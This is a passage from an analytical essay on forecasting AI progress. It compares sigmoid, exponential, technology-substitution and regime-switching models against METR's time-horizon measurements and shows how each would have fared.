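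The growth rate is the slope of ln f, which is about k − x/α in the middle stretch. It starts near k and falls by 1 with every midpoint that passes. This is because the slope of ln σ(x − iα) is 1 − σ(x − iα), which is close to 1 before that curve's midpoint and close to 0 after it, so the sum of these slopes is roughly the number of curves that have not yet reached their midpoints.

On a log chart, the theorem's curve bends downwards from the first midpoint to the last. Ge and colleagues describe this stretch as continued exponential progress with a shrinking base, whereas METR's chart seems to show a steady exponential.

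The steady decline also depends on a doubtful feature of the simplified formula. A logistic curve grows exponentially long before its midpoint, so the formula has each driver multiplying ability at its full exponential rate before anyone has invented it. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data doesn't do this for reasoning, because its bracketed term stays at 1 until reasoning training arrives. The difference is large, and can be illustrated using four drivers with midpoints at times 3, 6, 9 and 12, by comparing the theorem's formula with factors of the form 1 + 19σ, each of which eventually multiplies ability by 20.

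| Time | Midpoints passed | Growth rate with factors σ | Growth rate with factors 1 + 19σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| 4.5 | 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 7.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 10.5 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 13.5 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With the second formula, growth is nearly constant while drivers keep arriving and then collapses after the last one, much as in a raw sum. Both columns plateau because both lists of drivers end at four. A model with a fixed number of bounded curves has to level off, whatever the data. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes progress will plateau without a significant breakthrough.

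### The reading for Claude Opus 4.6

The inflection date limits how high the single sigmoid's ceiling can be. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after the inflection point, so the curve was already above half its ceiling. If the curve passed exactly through GPT-5's measured value of 2 hours 17 minutes, the ceiling is below 4 hours 34 minutes. The curve's total squared error over 15 models allows it to miss that value by at most 20 minutes, which raises the limit to about 5 hours 15 minutes.

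The Wharton preprint's 15 models don't include Opus 4.5, although METR had posted its horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, eleven days after that date. Its horizon, as later corrected, is 11 hours 59 minutes, more than twice the sigmoid's highest possible ceiling.

This reading was very uncertain, but the sigmoid's ceiling is still too low. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests many alternative analyses of the data. Reasonable alternatives to the success-rate formula lower recent horizons by up to 35%, which would put Opus 4.6 at nearly 8 hours. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowers its horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning problems. Both estimates are above the ceiling,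 and the bottom of METR's 95% interval, 5.3 hours, is about level with it. However, the comparison crosses from METR's first task suite to its second, which may account for part of the gap.

However, Opus 4.6 also exceeded the exponential forecast. Extending GPT-5's measured time horizon at one doubling every six or seven months, the pace METR had estimated for the period since 2019, gives only about four and a half hours for late February 2026. The sigmoid and the old exponential were therefore too low by about the same factor. Opus 4.6 showed most clearly that progress had become faster than the seven-year trend, and no single logistic curve can reproduce such a rise in the growth rate. Epoch AI also found faster progress on three of its four measures that April.

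The two forecasts diverged later in the year. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about a working week in the autumn, the old exponential forecast was too low by a factor of about four and the sigmoid forecast by about nine.

Opus 4.6's result hardly tests the product model's plateau, because the model's projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. The model's ceiling can also be bounded. A logistic curve can at most double after its inflection point, and so can the bracket containing the reasoning curve. The final level is therefore less than four times the level on 6 June 2026. That level was about six or seven hours, which puts the ceiling below 28 hours. GPT-6 Astra's result is above this bound, but it is one result on a different set of tasks.

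It would be unfair to treat either curve as a prediction, since Ge and colleagues wrote that they did not aim to produce a rigorous forecast and that both continued exponential growth and a plateau were plausible. Elsewhere they made stronger claims, such as that "the data does not support exponential growth, even in shorter-term horizons". The version for the machine-learning conference ICML kept the disclaimer but had a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The weaker claim, that a plateau is plausible, has held up better. In early 2026 the data did not rule out an S-curve, but they also gave no good reason to put its inflection point in June 2025.

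### Forecasts that called the plateau too early

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, put the Wharton paper at the top of his list of premature S-curves, above the solar power and birth-rate forecasts. He accepts that such trends end, and notes that South Korea's birth rate may have stopped falling last year, but he objects that forecasters place the bend at the time of their forecast. He wants anyone who predicts a plateau to either explain the process behind the trend or fall back on Lindy's law.

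The pattern matches the results of Modis and of Sandberg and colleagues, whose fitted curves put the inflection point near the present and the ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues add forecasts of "peak oil" to the list, along with a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that predicted a total of 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. When they wrote in 2021, the count was at least ten times that.

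But Alexander picked cases in which the plateau came late or hasn't come, so they don't show how often predictions of a plateau fail. Anyone could also list trends that people extended for too long, such as the airspeed record. Alexander's examples are good evidence that it's hard to predict when a curve will bend, but they don't show that an exponential is usually the safer forecast.

In *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, Runchey objects to both sigmoid and exponential models. Runchey argues that a useful model should specify in advance what would prove it wrong, and that METR's exponential doesn't, because a surprising result only changes the estimated doubling time. That is true of a bare trend line, but an exponential with a stated error band, like Farmer and Lafond's random walk, does rule out some results. The single sigmoid does fairly well by this standard, since its ceiling was low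 enough for one new AI model to refute it within weeks.

Runchey proposes the log-periodic curve that Jin and colleagues tried fitting to their count of AI systems, because a forecaster who uses it must give a date range for a change of regime. Runchey concedes that METR's record is too short to estimate the curve's seven parameters.

### Evidence for a ceiling from outside the trend

If forecasters can't estimate the ceiling from the trend itself, they have to look at the inputs that drive progress. Alexander suggests that a good engineer could have worked out roughly where ramjets would stop improving. For AI, the corresponding limits are on computing power, electricity, training data and money.

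A limit on an input has to be converted into a limit on the measure of progress. Suppose every tenfold increase in the computing power used for reasoning training multiplies the time horizon by five, and that chips, power and budgets allow two more tenfold increases. Scaling up this training can then raise the horizon at most 25-fold. If the true multiplier is three, the maximum gain is 9-fold, and if it is eight, the maximum is 64-fold. A less than threefold uncertainty in the multiplier becomes a sevenfold uncertainty in the ceiling, even when the input limit is known exactly. This is still much narrower than the hundredfold range of ceilings consistent with early measurements.

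Cost limits often make it easier to estimate when progress will slow than where it will level off. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's faster estimates from early 2026, argues that the pace will probably ease in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute spending. If reinforcement learning uses a sixteenth of a developer's compute and grows 16-fold a year while the total grows fourfold, its share quadruples each year and reaches the whole budget in two years. After that, it can grow only as fast as the total, so its doubling time rises from three months to six. This is a bend between two exponentials, like the one in Spain's weak lockdown, and a logistic curve fitted to it would wrongly imply a ceiling.

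Data limits are harder to estimate because developers can change what counts as data. Alexander points out that researchers keep inventing ways to generate more when the supply runs short, and nobody knows how long they can continue.

Even a physical limit may not help much in estimating where a curve will level off. The amount of oil in the ground is finite, and in 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert used that fact to predict that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American production did peak in 1970, but world production kept rising past 2000, and by 2018 shale drilling had taken American output above its old peak. New technology had made more of the finite supply worth extracting.

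The practical course is to use the outside evidence to give the fit a range of ceilings with probabilities attached, rather than let the software choose one. With measurements as noisy as METR's, fitting the curve will barely change that range until the curve is well on its way to levelling off. The forecaster should therefore publish the range beside the forecast and show how doubling or halving the range changes the forecast.

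## Modelling the handoff from one driver to the next

Forecasters of energy, steel and memory chips have modelled handoffs between technologies for decades, usually by following market shares. This avoids the problem of an unknown ceiling, because a share can't exceed 100%. But forecasters of AI progress want to know the size of the total, which market shares don't measure.

### One technology replacing another

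The standard model comes from Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*. Let f be the new technology's share of the market. The share grows in proportion to itself and to the part of the market that the old technology still holds, so df/dt = b·f(1 − f). The solution is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, which becomes a straight line in log-odds:

ln(f/(1 − f)) = a + bt

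Two readings are enough to determine the line. Suppose the new technology has 5% of the market today and 20% a year later. Its odds against the old technology rise from 1:19 to 1:4, a factor of 4.75, so b = ln(4.75) = 1.56 per year. To reach a 50% share, the odds must rise by another factor of 4, to 1:1. That takes ln(4)/1.56 = 0.89 years, or about 11 months from the second reading. The share passes 90% about 17 months after that.

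This date is sensitive to small counting errors when the shares are small. If the 5% came from counting 2 products out of 40, one product more or fewer would put the halfway point anywhere from 7 to 15 months after the second reading.

The slope b is also the difference between the growth rates of the two technologies. In the example, the new technology could be growing 4.75-fold a year while the old one stays constant, or the old one could be shrinking by 79% a year while the new one stays constant. Both cases give the same line, but the total rises in the first and falls in the second.

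Fisher and Pry found that the formula fitted a wide variety of past substitutions very well. They applied it only to substitutions that had already progressed by a few percent, and assumed that those would run to completion.

### Several energy sources at once

With three or more competitors, the shares can't all follow logistic curves and still add up to 100%. Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, dealt with this by letting one technology at a time absorb the difference. New technologies grow logistically and old ones decline logistically. The oldest technology that is still gaining share, j, gets whatever the others leave:

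fⱼ(t) = 1 − Σ fᵢ(t), summed over all the others

If wood has 10% of the energy market, oil 25% and gas 5%, coal has the remaining 60%. As oil and gas grow, coal's share peaks and then falls. Once its log-odds follow a nearly straight line again (formally, when the ratio of their curvature to their slope reaches its minimum), the model switches coal to a logistic decline and calculates the next-oldest technology's share as the remainder.

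Marchetti and Nakicenovic tried these rules on about 300 cases and reported consistently good fits. A new source of energy took about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the world market, and the leading source peaked at 60–70%. In one test, they fitted the curves to data from 1900 to 1920 alone and compared the projections with data from the next fifty years. Despite a depression and a world war in that period, the largest error they mention was about 7 percentage points, for natural gas.

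Their forecast for the following decades went badly wrong. Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2008), in *Energy scenarios*, give the comparison for the end of the century:

| Source | Forecast share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | 25% | 37% |
| Natural gas | 52% | about 25% |
| Coal | 10% | about 25% |

The shares hardly moved after the mid-1980s, so a forecast of no change would have done much better from then on. The successful test on 1920 data was less demanding than it looks, because Marchetti and Nakicenovic had worked out their rules from cases whose outcomes they already knew.

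Devezas and colleagues try to rescue the pattern by combining oil and gas into one competitor and treating energy saved through efficiency as another. If the world produces 1.5 times as much per unit of energy as before, a fuel with 45% of the market is credited with 30%, and the other 15 percentage points go to efficiency. The shares then look logistic again. This may be a sensible description of what happened after the oil shocks, but nobody was counting efficiency as an energy source when the forecast was made. If AI forecasters can redefine the drivers after a miss, their models will be similarly hard to prove wrong.

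### Product generations

Norton and Bass (1987), in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations*, put the total back in. Each generation of a product has a potential market m and an adoption curve F, which starts at 0 on the launch date and rises towards 1:

F(t) = (1 − exp(−(p + q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)·exp(−(p + q)t))

Here p measures how readily people adopt without following others, and q how strongly existing users draw in new ones. If the second generation arrives at time τ, sales of the two are

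S₁ = m₁F₁(t) · (1 − F₂(t − τ))

S₂ = F₂(t − τ) · (m₂ + m₁F₁(t))

The second generation takes customers from the first and also opens a market of its own. Suppose the market potentials are m₁ = 100 and m₂ = 50, and the first generation has reached 90% of its potential and the second 50%. The first then sells 90 × 0.5 = 45 units, and the second sells 0.5 × (50 + 90) = 70.

When the two equations are added, the switching terms cancel. The total is a raw sum of S-curves, m₁F₁ + m₂F₂, which is 90 + 25 = 115 in the example. The handoff therefore changes each driver's share of the total but not the total. Data on shares can still help a forecaster, because they are extra evidence about how far along F₂ is.

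Norton and Bass applied the model to successive generations of computer chips, fitting it to part of the record and projecting later shipments. They used the same p and q for every generation. If successive drivers of AI progress also spread at similar speeds, a forecaster could take the shape of the next curve from earlier ones and would need only its launch date and size, though these are the two hardest things to know. Unlike a logistic curve, each curve in the model is exactly zero before launch.

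### Why old technologies hold on

Some handoffs take much longer than others, even within one industry. *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016) examines ten new generations of lithography equipment launched between 1972 and 2009. These machines print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. At launch, every generation could print finer patterns than its predecessor, which customers badly wanted, but three of the ten never took the lead.

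Adner and Kapoor attribute the differences to whether the new machine needed complements that didn't exist yet, such as new masks and light-sensitive coatings, and whether the old machine could still improve.

| New complements needed | Room to improve the old technology | Cases | Years from first sale to overtaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Little | 4 | 3 on average |
| Few | Much | 1 | 7 |
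| Many | Much | 3 | More than 11 on average; one never did |
| Many | Little | 2 | Neither ever did |

The first machines to use deep-ultraviolet light at 248 nanometres went on sale in 1988 and took eleven years to dominate. Manufacturers had to wait for a new kind of coating, and meanwhile a better mask technique let the older machines print features of 350 nanometres instead of 500. Burg and Ausubel link the last of their six waves of chip density to this technology. Researchers had demonstrated it in 1982, but the midpoint of the wave came in 2008, so a forecaster who started the wave at the demonstration would have been decades early.

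The scheme is hard to use for forecasting because Adner and Kapoor measured the old technology's room to improve by how much it improved after the new one came out, which a forecaster can't know in advance. Their industry experts agreed about where the technical limits lay, so an informed guess may be possible, but ten cases, with only one in the second row, are too few to show how good such guesses are.

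Reasoning training seems to belong in the top half of the table. Its main complements, strong pretrained models and plenty of mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, already existed when o1 came out. Where answers are hard to check, the complements are still missing, so the handoff could be much slower.

### What a share would mean in AI

One possible measure of the handoff is the share of frontier releases that are reasoning models. That share was zero before September 2024 and is now close to 100%, so by this measure the handoff is over. But every reasoning model is also a pretrained model, and this measure counts it entirely toward the newer driver.

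The share of training compute used for reinforcement learning (RL) gives a more detailed way to divide credit between the drivers. The leading American developers don't publish it, though, and the known figures come mostly from smaller or more open ones. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates the share for three models from early 2025. The 2026 figures are for two coding models from Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool. Both start from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot. A Cursor vice president, quoted in Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of Composer 2's compute. Cursor says its own training accounted for 85% of Composer 2.5's compute.

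| Model | What the share covers | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | RL | Under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | RL | Under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RL | About 17% |
| Composer 2 | All of Cursor's training | About 75% |
| Composer 2.5 | All of Cursor's training | 85% |

Fitting a Fisher–Pry line to these figures would be a mistake. Cursor's figures include further pretraining on code, so the share for RL alone is smaller than they suggest. Cursor also builds on another developer's base model and specialises in one use, which makes it a poor guide to laboratories that pretrain their own.

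Even in a perfect data series, RL's share of training compute would depend on whether compute is counted in operations or in money. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in RL. At the middle of both ranges, an operation costs twice as much in RL as in pretraining, so RL's share of DeepSeek-R1's training rises from 17% of the operations to 29% of the cost.

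A driver's share of compute also doesn't measure its share of progress. Llama-Nemotron Ultra matched DeepSeek-R1 on benchmarks with a far smaller RL stage, because Nvidia had first trained it on examples of reasoning written by R1. Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale* reports that the first reasoning models took only about 1% more compute to train than their base models. Most of their headline results also depended on using about 30 times as much compute to answer each question, which a share of training compute doesn't include.

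### The temporary boost

The compute used for RL can't keep growing rapidly once it is a large share of the total, so the essay *METR Time Horizons* forecasts slower progress in 2026 or 2027. Epoch AI made the same argument in May 2025. OpenAI had used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's and released o3 four months after o1, while total training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, RL might reach its limit within a year.

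Marchetti and Nakicenovic found a similar pattern in energy. New sources often grew very fast on outside investment, then slowed when they reached 2 or 3% of the market. Anyone extrapolating from the early growth would have expected the handoff much sooner than it came.

The timing depends on how fast RL compute grows, which is uncertain. Epoch AI's rate of tenfold every four months, which came from a single pair of models, is 1,000-fold a year, or 250-fold relative to the total. At that rate, RL would catch up with the total in 10 months from a starting share of 1% and in 15 months from 0.1%, so not knowing the starting share matters little. If RL compute grew tenfold a year instead, catching up from 1% would take five years.

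Progress does not appear to have slowed in 2026. Time horizons doubled roughly every four or five months between Claude Opus 4.6 in February and GPT-6 Astra in the autumn, although the two measurements come from different sets of tasks. Forecasts of a return to the earlier seven-month doubling time in 2026 were either wrong or too early.

Pretraining seems to have picked up at the same time, so this doesn't show that RL escaped its limit. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone* explains that developers had lacked the compute to scale up pretraining while also running experiments and serving customers, and that OpenAI gave GPT-5 less pretraining than its predecessor. Those shortages were easing. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, also attribute OpenAI's gains over the previous 18 months to RL on one base model and describe pretraining as open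 for scaling again. Claude Mythos Preview's high price also suggests that pretraining had picked up. Better methods may have helped too. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

A trend in time horizons can't separate these causes, but the speed limit is easier to see. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI in November 2026. Once developers stop shifting compute to RL from other uses, RL compute can't grow much faster than that for long.

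### Complements and competitors

Substitution models assume that a gain for one technology is a loss for another. In *Technological Learning, Technological Substitution and Technological Change*, Robinson argues that simple competitive models are misleading because technologies that help each other are probably as important to overall development as those that compete. Pretraining and RL compete for chips, but each also makes the other more valuable, as in the product model of base and reasoning ability.

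Suppose, for illustration, that the time horizon quadruples with each tenfold increase in pretraining compute (P) and triples with each tenfold increase in RL compute (R). The horizon is then proportional to P^0.60 · R^0.48, and the best share of a fixed budget for RL is 0.48/(0.60 + 0.48), or 44%. A developer starting at 1% would raise RL's share to 44% and stop, while a Fisher–Pry line fitted to the early shares would keep rising toward 100%.

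Now let the total budget grow fourfold a year.

| Situation | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|
| Pretraining alone, before RL | 10 months |
| Both growing, with RL's share steady at 44% | 5.6 months |
| RL growing, pretraining frozen | 12.6 months |

On these numbers, raising RL's share from 1% to 44% also gives a one-off gain of about fourfold, after allowing for the compute that pretraining loses. This temporary boost ends when the share stops rising, but progress afterwards is much faster than before RL arrived because two drivers are now growing instead of one. If RL had replaced pretraining instead of adding to it, progress would be slower than it was at the start. The forecast here therefore depends more on how the forecaster thinks the drivers combine than on the date of the handoff.

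When drivers are complements, a driver that has been gaining share can also lose it, which the Fisher–Pry model doesn't allow. Cursor says in *Composer 2.5* that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. It doesn't say how it will divide the compute, but doing its own pretraining could well push the later stages' share below 85%.

The other failure is that the model can't predict when a new driver will appear. Reasoning models had a share of zero in 2023, and the log-odds of zero are minus infinity, so no line can start there. Marchetti and Nakicenovic say that their model "does not predict the introduction of a new technology". To include a successor to nuclear power, they assumed that solar or fusion would arrive in 2000 and spread at the same rate as nuclear.

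Energy curves fitted to data up to 1920 omitted nuclear power, but this made no difference for fifty years because new energy sources spread so slowly. Reasoning models, by contrast, took over the frontier within about two years of o1. By the time a forecaster has two usable measurements of the next driver's share, much of that handoff may be over, so any longer-range forecast needs a separate estimate of when an unseen successor will arrive.

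## Fitting a regime-switching model

In a regime-switching model, an unobserved state sets the growth rate. A forecaster needs to know how often the growth rate changes and what it changes to, but not what will drive progress next. *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series* (Hamilton, 1989) introduced the standard version and applied it to postwar US output.

### Two states and a chance of switching

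Let g(t) be the number of doublings in the time horizon during quarter t. In a two-state model,

g(t) = μ(s) + e(t)

where s is the state in that quarter, μ(s) is the average gain in that state, and e(t) is noise with standard deviation σ. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months in the fast state and every seven months in the slow one. The average gains are then 3/4 = 0.75 and 3/7 = 0.43 doublings a quarter.

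The state follows a Markov chain, which means the chance of each state next quarter depends only on the state this quarter. A transition matrix lists these chances. Here the chance of switching is 5% a quarter in either direction.

| This quarter | Fast next quarter | Slow next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Slow | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If a regime continues from one quarter to the next with probability p, it lasts exactly d quarters with probability p^(d−1)(1 − p). Its expected duration is 1/(1 − p) quarters, which is 20 quarters, or five years, when p = 0.95. The two states can have different values of p. In a model of the US economy, an expansion might continue with probability 0.90 and a recession with probability 0.75, which gives expected durations of 10 and 4 quarters.

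### The forecast for two years

Suppose the trend is in the fast state now. The probability of being in the fast state k quarters later is ½ + ½ · 0.9^k, because each quarter shrinks its distance from one half by a factor of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. It is 95% after one quarter and 72% after eight. Adding up these probabilities gives an average of 6.56 fast quarters and 1.44 slow ones over the next two years, so the expected gain is

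6.56 × 0.75 + 1.44 × 0.43 = 5.5 doublings

against 6 if the fast trend simply continues. Half a doubling is less than the error in a typical reading of the time horizon, so a single result in two years' time could hardly tell the two forecasts apart.

Over two years, the regime-switching model's forecast differs from the single exponential's more in the lower tail than in the average. There is a 66% chance (0.95⁸) that no switch occurs and the gain is 6 doublings, apart from noise, so the two models have the same median forecast. But the regime-switching model gives about a 20% chance of fewer than five doublings. Over longer periods the averages also diverge. The expected gain over five years is 13 doublings instead of 15, and growth eventually averages one doubling every 5.1 months.

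Changing the chance of switching has little effect. The expected two-year gain is 5.8 doublings with a 2% chance per quarter and 5.2 with a 10% chance. The choice of states matters more. If the second state had no growth, the expected gain would fall to 4.9 even with the original 5% chance of switching.

### Updating the probability of each state

Nobody observes the state, so the forecaster has to infer it from the growth figures. Hamilton's filter does this with one short calculation per quarter. Let π be last quarter's probability of the fast state. The filter first allows for a possible switch:

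q = 0.95π + 0.05(1 − π)

It then weighs q by how well each state explains the new gain g. With normally distributed noise, the weight for each state is f = exp(−(g − μ)²/(2σ²)), and the new probability of the fast state is

q · f(fast) / (q · f(fast) + (1 − q) · f(slow))

Suppose the forecaster was 90% sure of the fast state, and the horizon then grows by only 0.30 doublings in a quarter. Let σ be 0.3. Before the new figure arrives, q is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86. The weight for the fast state is exp(−0.45²/0.18) = 0.325, and the weight for the slow state is 0.912. The new probability is therefore

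0.86 × 0.325 / (0.86 × 0.325 + 0.14 × 0.912) = 0.69

One poor quarter has cut the probability of being in the fast state from 86% to 69%. If growth fell to the slow state's average after a long fast spell and stayed there, the filtered probability would take about a year to drop below 50%.

Real readings of the time horizon are much noisier than this. If each one has an error of 0.7 doublings, the difference between two has an error of about 1.0. With σ = 1, the same poor quarter cuts the probability only from 86% to 85%. Even after an endless run of quarters at the fast average, the filter's probability for the fast state would be just 62%. This basic version wastes information, because a reading that is too high raises one quarter's gain and lowers the next one's, but the filter treats the two errors as unrelated. A version that estimates the true level of the horizon along with the state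 would do better.

*Markov Switching* (Song and Woźniak, 2020) distinguishes these filtered probabilities, which use only data up to a given date, from smoothed probabilities, which use the whole record. Smoothed probabilities are better for dating past regimes, but they depend on later data that a forecaster doesn't yet have. If the switch to reasoning training looks sharp and early on a chart of smoothed probabilities, that isn't evidence that anyone could have detected it at the time.

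### Estimating the model

The forecaster also has to estimate the two growth rates, the noise and the two switching probabilities. Each update of the filter gives the probability density of that quarter's gain, given all the earlier gains. The product of these densities is the likelihood, and a computer searches for the parameter values that maximize it.

Hamilton's estimates divided the postwar record into periods of positive and negative growth that broadly matched expansions and recessions. A typical recession left output permanently 3% lower. Hamilton suggested that the model could serve as an objective way of defining recessions.

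Hamilton's result was fragile. In *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach*, Boldin applied the same model to revised output figures and recovered similar estimates only with Hamilton's years (1952 to 1984) and particular starting values for the search. Two other solutions had higher likelihoods, and neither split the record into recessions and expansions. When Boldin extended the sample, Hamilton's solution disappeared.

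That sample had about 130 quarters and seven recessions, while a time-horizon series has about 30 quarters and perhaps one or two changes of pace. If the series shows a single switch, from slow to fast in late 2024, it contains no example of the fast state ending, so the likelihood is highest when the chance of leaving that state is zero or very close to it. The expected duration of the fast state, 1/(1 − p), then becomes infinite, and the fitted model extends the fast exponential. The forecaster would have to supply the 5% in the example, because it could not have come from such a series.

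### Why recurring states suit business cycles better

Hamilton's model assumes that the trend moves back and forth between the same few states. That is reasonable for an economy, because recessions are similar enough that pooling data on them improves the estimates. Drivers of AI progress don't recur in this way. Developers won't go back to working without reasoning training, and whatever follows it will have its own growth rate.

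Growth can return to an earlier rate even if whatever drove it then can't recur. Forecasters who expected the boost from reinforcement learning to fade in 2026 predicted something close to the old seven-month doubling time. The two-state model makes the stronger assumption that growth will always be at one of those two rates, so it can never fall below the slower one. A two-state model fitted to the airspeed record up to 1965 would have had two positive growth rates and no way to represent the plateau that followed.

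*Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2004 working paper; journal article 2006) points out that the assumption is useful when it is true, because it leaves fewer parameters to estimate. When it is false, the estimates are inconsistent, meaning they don't settle on the right values however much data arrives.

### Regimes that only move forward

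The usual alternative is a change-point model, in which every new regime is different from the earlier ones. Chib (1998), in *Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models*, showed that this is a Markov chain whose state can only stay where it is or move to the next number. With three regimes, the transition matrix is

| This period | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p₁ | 1 − p₁ | 0 |
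| 2 | 0 | p₂ | 1 − p₂ |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The zeros reduce the number of switching probabilities for four regimes from 12, when any regime can recur, to three, when they occur in a fixed sequence. The piecewise line that Epoch AI fitted to its capability measures is a simpler model of this kind, with at most one break. The zeros aren't always necessary. Song and Woźniak note some evidence that a model with an unrestricted matrix can recover similar patterns while fitting the data and predicting new data at least as well.

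The 1 in the bottom row is a serious problem for forecasting because it means the trend can never leave the last regime. Chib's model can date past changes and show how uncertain those dates are, but it forecasts by extending the current growth rate indefinitely. For a series of time horizons, that forecast is again a single exponential, fitted to the data since the last break.

### Learning about future regimes from past ones

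Pesaran and colleagues replaced that last row so that new regimes could keep arriving after the end of the data. Their central idea is to treat the parameters of each regime as draws from a common distribution. In the simplest case, with only a growth rate to draw, regime j has

μⱼ ~ Normal(m, v²)

and the forecaster estimates m and v from the past regimes. To make a forecast, a computer simulates many possible futures. In each period it decides at random whether the current regime ends, and if so it draws a new growth rate from the learned distribution. If past regimes were much alike, v is small and the next regime will probably resemble them too. If they differed widely, so will the simulated futures.

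Pesaran and colleagues tested a model that allows for new breaks on the interest rate of three-month US Treasury bills. They found six breaks in monthly data from 1947 to 1997 and used the data to forecast each of the next 60 months. The typical error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.00 to 2.06 for three simpler methods: fitting one model to the full record, fitting it to the last five years, and giving older data less weight. The advantage was largest in 2001 and 2002, after rates had fallen sharply. In those years, the outcome was far out in the tails of the forecast two thirds of the time if the forecast allowed no new breaks, and never if it allowed them.

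However, all 60 forecasts start from December 1997, so this is closer to one success than to 60. The average parameters of the past regimes imply a long-run interest rate of about 3.4%, while the actual rate in late 1997 was about 5%. Allowing for a new regime therefore probably lowered the forecast, and rates happened to fall.

### An unknown number of breaks

Koop and Potter (2007), in *Estimation and Forecasting in Models with Multiple Breaks*, changed two further assumptions. Chib's method requires the forecaster to set the number of breaks in the record, usually by trying several numbers and comparing the fits. Koop and Potter let some breaks fall after the record ends, so the number within it can be estimated.

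Koop and Potter also changed the assumption about how long regimes last. With a constant chance of switching, a shorter regime is always more likely than a longer one, and a regime with an expected duration of 20 quarters has a 23% chance of ending within five. They instead gave the duration (minus one) a Poisson distribution, which makes such an early end practically impossible when the average is known to be 20 quarters. The average duration can differ between regimes, and the model uses the lengths of completed regimes to estimate how long future ones are likely to last. In a related extension, *A Markov Switching Model of GNP Growth With Duration Dependence* (Lam, 1997) lets the chance of switching depend on a regime's age.

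*Forecasting and Estimating Multiple Change-Point Models* (Koop and Potter, 2004), an earlier version of the paper, found about 40 regimes in the volatility of US output growth between 1947 and 2004, far more than in models with a few large breaks. Its forecast distribution for the next quarter was slightly wider, with fatter tails, than that of a model with one break, because it allowed a new regime to begin at any time and the one-break model did not.

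The models also differ in how they set the growth rate after a break. Koop and Potter centre each new regime's growth rate on that of the regime before it, while Pesaran and colleagues centre it on the average of all past regimes. Koop and Potter argue that in a time series the latest regime should have the most influence.

### How these models have forecast

Bauwens, Koop and colleagues (2011) made a broader comparison in *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series*. They tested eight models with breaks, including that of Pesaran and colleagues and a simplified version of Koop and Potter's, on 60 US economic series. They compared these with simple models without breaks, most of which used only the last few years of data. After each forecast, they added one observation and refitted every model. The table gives the share of series for which a break model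 ranked first.

| Series | Forecast horizon | Smallest point error | Best on the whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 1 quarter | 85% | About 20% |
| Quarterly | 4 quarters | 77% | About 20% |
| Monthly | 1 month | 67% | 5% |
| Monthly | 12 months | 67% | 0% |

The gaps in the point-error column were nearly all under 5%, and their average was not statistically significant. The comparison is also between the best break model for each series and the best simple one, both chosen after the results were in. No single model was consistently best, so a forecaster could not have known which to use.

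The last column scores each method by the probability density it gave to what actually happened, and by that measure the simple models nearly always won. Their average advantage on monthly series grew from 6% at one month to 16% at a year, although these averages weren't statistically significant either. Bauwens and colleagues attribute the contrast at least partly to how wide the distributions were. The main reason to use a regime model for AI is to get a better distribution, with a sensible chance of a slowdown, so this result is more troubling than the earlier ones. Economic series behave quite differently from AI capabilities, and none of the forecasts went beyond a year, but refitting a simple trend to recent data is evidently hard to beat.

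### What two or three breaks can tell a forecaster

Suppose a time-horizon series covers 31 quarters and has had two breaks, with doubling times of 7, 5.5 and then 4 months. With enough AI models in the series, a forecaster can get a fair estimate of the current growth rate and rough dates for the breaks, but a much less precise estimate of how often breaks occur. With a uniform prior on the quarterly probability of a break, two breaks in 31 quarters give a 90% range of 2.6% to 18% for that probability, which corresponds to an expected time between breaks of 16 months to nearly ten years.

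The growth rate after the next break is even less certain. The three regimes grew at 1.7, 2.2 and 3.0 doublings a year. Treating these as three exact draws from a normal distribution, with no other information about its mean or spread, gives a 95% range for the next draw of −0.9 to 5.5 doublings a year. That range runs from the horizon nearly halving every year to it doubling about every two months.

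With so little data, the results depend heavily on the prior, which is the probability distribution the forecaster assigns to an unknown quantity before seeing the data. Two choices about the prior matter especially.

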